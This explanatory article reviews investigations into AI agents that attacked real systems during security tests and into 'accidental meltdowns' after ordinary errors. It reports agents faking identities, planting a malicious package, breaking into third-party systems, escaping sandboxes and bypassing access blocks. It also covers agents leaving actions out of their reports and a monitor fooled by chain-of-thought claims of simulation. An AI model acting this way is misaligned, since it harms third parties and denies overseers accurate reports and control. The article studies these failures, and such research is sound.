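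This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each piece of evidence looked real, and the copies had not seen the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave an agent that trusted its instructions some reason to discount the evidence. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even when its plan required it to search for cryptocurrency, an unlikely part of a security exercise.

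Opus 4.7 made a different error. It correctly wrote that it had reached a real company's website, and it counted 433 real users, but it wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack the site. It thought the site belonged to the exercise because the name matched and the network could reach it. When the researchers replayed key moments, the model questioned in its reasoning who owned the site or who had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time.

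A model does not always write down everything that affects its choices, and what it does write can mislead a reader. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript with and without the chain of thought. The monitor flagged about half of the actions without it but only about 1% with it, because the references to a simulation in the chain of thought led it to classify the actions as allowed.

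### Asking the agent questions

The researchers also stopped each transcript at many points, inserted a question from a person and recorded the model's answer. Just after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. The rate dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400. The evidence that the internet was real grew over this period, so a model weighing it fairly should have acknowledged possible real-world effects more often.

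Its answers also depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced what it was doing only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less.

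In 75% of its first answers, Opus 4.7 said it was authorised. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

Such concessions are hard to interpret because a pointed question can suggest its own answer. The researchers told the research model that it had treated evidence for a simulation as decisive and explained away the rest, then asked whether that was biased. It agreed at least partly in every case, but a model trained to be agreeable might do the same whether or not it had been biased. The changes over time in Mythos 5's answers to the same question are better evidence, since the wording can't account for them.

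### Rerunning from a chosen point with edited evidence

To find out what caused an action, the researchers returned to a moment shortly before it, changed something in the transcript and let the model continue from there. They repeated this many times and compared how often the model took the action with and without the change. This was the closest the investigation came to a controlled experiment, and it did not depend on the model's own explanation of its behavior.

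Investigators reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs of a real network, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it falsely believed the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

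One edit did stop Mythos 5 from continuing by the original route. It made a line of output state flatly that the server was live on the public internet and not a copy. In 22% of reruns with this edit, the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package. It seems to have treated any remaining doubt about whether the server was real as permission to proceed. That fits recklessness better than an honest mistake, and it is also evidence against the model having an aim that required attacking real systems.

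The researchers then inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. This resembles the goal drift in the simulated investment funds, where agents tended to continue the pattern of their earlier actions.

Opus 4.7 responded mainly to information about permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. When they added a banner stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages and data. An explicit prohibition in the user's message reduced the rate to zero. The model's mistake about permission therefore affected its behavior,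 though it had made no effort to check whether access was permitted.

The research model had stopped on its own after recognising a real company's name. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. How reassuring that is depends on whether successive decisions are independent. If they were, the chance of stopping at some point in the next 100 actions would be:

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

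If the same reasoning carried over from one decision to the next, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Reruns also have weaknesses. In reruns that lasted several turns, a Claude model made up the outside systems' responses, which may not have resembled real ones. The agent being rerun also started with a long record of its own misbehaviour and may have just continued it. A rerun can therefore show what would have changed an agent's course late in the run without explaining how the agent reached that point.

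### Examining the model's internal activations

Anthropic also looked for beliefs that the models had not written down. As a model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text. A natural language autoencoder turns these into a written description. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

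Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not. The template lens found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not express.

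The evidence is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. Autoencoders can produce false details. Some descriptions stated that the model was "building a justification for continuing", but at those points the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the tool may only have summarised the text. A stable sign of rationalisation appeared in just 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless.

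A comparison within the research model's answers is somewhat more convincing. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not attack a real target but then carried on anyway, and 10 of these showed the same sign. The researchers found no reliable case of it when the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but 10 cases are too few to establish a motive.

### Rebuilding the situation in a simulation

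Reruns begin in the middle of a bad transcript, so the researchers also built new scenarios and ran models through them from the start. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the permitted scope. In another, the model could not finish a coding or data task without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. An automated auditor, also a language model, simulated the outside world.

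| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included faking an identity, planting a malicious package and breaking into a third party's system. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse on this measure than every other production model in all the replications, but its own chart for the sandbox task shows Sonnet 4.6 doing worse. In the capture-the-flag task, the two newest models did much better than Mythos 5 but worse than Opus 4.6, which is several releases older.

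The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. The models were also right whenever they concluded they were in a simulation. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. An investigator can't tell from these runs whether the model was reasoning well or making excuses.

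A third scenario imitated the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated company, but a variant of Opus 4.8 did in 38% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately trained this variant in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the developer did not intend. Training that rewards results regardless of how the agent achieves them can therefore produce this kind of attack, even if the agent has no separate grievance or plan.

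### Why Anthropic changed its account

On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, saying that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By 31 August, Anthropic had added two faults in the models to its explanation, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September assessment calls these faults biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when that could cause harm.

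The July account relied on what the models wrote, which Anthropic now thinks was not enough on its own to support such strong claims about Claude's beliefs. The reruns were the strongest evidence against the earlier explanation, because Mythos 5 continued at the same rate when it had more reason to think its target was real.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight in the four incidents. Mythos 5's plan fits this finding. The model had read in a document that a user at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. Publishing harmful code under that name was a way to get the user's login details, and Anthropic thinks it may have been the intended solution.

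One of the other models tried to stop, and another would have if it had been able to. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, failed because of a fault in the harness, and tried to give up seven more times. When researchers reran the research model with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command within four turns of losing its target in every rerun. An agent using the exercise as cover for another aim would have had little reason to stop.

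Anthropic reports no such exit test for Mythos 5, the model it is most worried about. Most of the experiments on that model tested whether it believed its surroundings were real, which is only indirect evidence of what it was trying to achieve. The finding that it had no further goal is plausible, because every step it took related to getting the flag, but the finding rests more on a lack of contrary evidence than on a test designed to reveal such a goal.

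Training partly explains the recklessness. Anthropic had built a few training environments in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

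### How others read the incidents

Some commentators place more weight on the testers' choices. Willison said AISI had accidentally attacked other companies by running models with their safety filters turned off. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* argues that models do not necessarily go rogue on their own, but testers can easily set them up to attack.

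The set-up explains why the agents were looking for weaknesses. It explains less about why they chose targets outside the exercise, or why Mythos 5 did so more often than other models under the same conditions. Opus 4.7 stopped when it read that access was prohibited. A tester's instructions and a model's dispositions therefore both affect the result.

The AISI case is harder to explain as a mistake, because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed and could not yet determine when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Both organisations published further analyses on 23 October. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty, citing the invented identities and the malicious code.

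Deceiving a software maintainer was useful for getting the code accepted, so the deception can be explained without an aim beyond the task. But it makes the agent's own explanations less trustworthy, because a model that has lied to a maintainer to advance its task might also give investigators a convenient answer.

AISI (2026) treats the model's failure to respect its limits as a separate question from the security of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed that they were being evaluated. If they noticed, their good results would be weak evidence of how they would act in an unmonitored run.

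OpenAI describes its own agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic may be using "goal" differently, which would explain why this description seems to contradict Anthropic's finding. OpenAI's task was meant to measure skill at exploiting a particular program, and an agent that steals the answer defeats that purpose even though it is still pursuing the flag.

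Anthropic published its September assessment before METR had independently investigated the same incidents. Their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. Outside investigators could usefully repeat the reruns and add the missing exit test, because many of Anthropic's figures come from Claude models grading other Claude models.

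### METR's catalogue of incidents

Studying a few transcripts closely cannot show how varied such behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which METR began for its Frontier Risk Report, collects cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It contained 44 cases by June 2026.

It grades each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the task's bounds, and the highest covers those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing or to discover it.

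Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the cases.

The catalogue cannot show how often such incidents occur, because METR chose the cases and does not know how many ordinary runs there were. METR took 18 cases from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Companies taking part in its assessment supplied two more anonymously. The remaining 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes more than how its models behave. METR adds that companies could have missed or withheld far worse incidents.

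The grades also don't distinguish between motives. An agent that hides a shortcut to please its user could receive the same deception score as one that hides preparations for its own plan.

### Unsafe reactions to ordinary errors

The security tests asked agents to attack something, which makes it hard to judge how much the request itself caused their behaviour. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University instead gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a personal website, and then introduced an error. They define an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to such an error, with no attacker involved.

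Four of the seven errors were on the agent's own computer: a missing file, missing software, a file the agent had no permission to read, and a file that required administrator rights. The other three were on the web: a missing page, a page without the requested details, and a site that refused repeated requests. The researchers tested six OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, along with Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, in up to four harnesses. They also ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code 80 times.

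Agents showed at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%). They left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user, including 41% of the actions that succeeded.

In one run, an agent could not open a protected file. It searched the computer, found that it had administrator rights and printed the system's stored settings, which exposed the secret in the file and the researchers' OpenAI key. It then gave the user the secret without opening the file. During an early trial, an agent found a page missing and read every text file in a researcher's public code repositories. One file contained a safety test with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

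The 64.9% figure includes behaviour that agents planned but did not carry out. With GPT-5 in Codex, agents attempted 74% of what they planned and succeeded in 85% of those attempts, so they carried out about 63% of the planned behaviours. The figure also depends on the mix of runs. The paper's run counts imply that about 43% of runs used the missing web page and 46% used GPT-5. The agents had wide permissions, and a user might find some of the behaviour counted as a meltdown helpful, such as emailing a site's owner to ask for a missing dataset.

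The grading seems fairly sound. A language model classified the behaviour, and human experts agreed with it on the type in 96.5% of the cases they checked and on the severity in 89.2%. A second model from another company agreed 82% of the time on whether a run contained a meltdown.

Runs without errors provide the most useful evidence of motive. In 406 successful runs of the same tasks, the grader found three unsafe behaviours, one of medium severity. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 when the researchers introduced an error. An agent with its own standing aim, such as collecting passwords, should have pursued it at least sometimes when everything worked. These agents misbehaved almost entirely when something blocked the task, which suggests reckless persistence.

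Greater ability may make this worse. Five of the 13 types of behaviour, including searching beyond the task and getting around access restrictions, became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Jha and colleagues regard this trend as tentative because they had few runs for most models. Having GPT-5 reason for longer did not reduce meltdowns.

An agent's persistence can also come from its harness. In one of the Claude Code runs, the agent was looking for a dataset that had never existed. It reached a missing page, worked out that the network was blocking the site, and stopped. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches the user's goal then prompted it to continue. The agent got around the block by two routes and saved instructions for doing so in its memory, where later agents could use them. It told the user about the bypass but not about the saved instructions.
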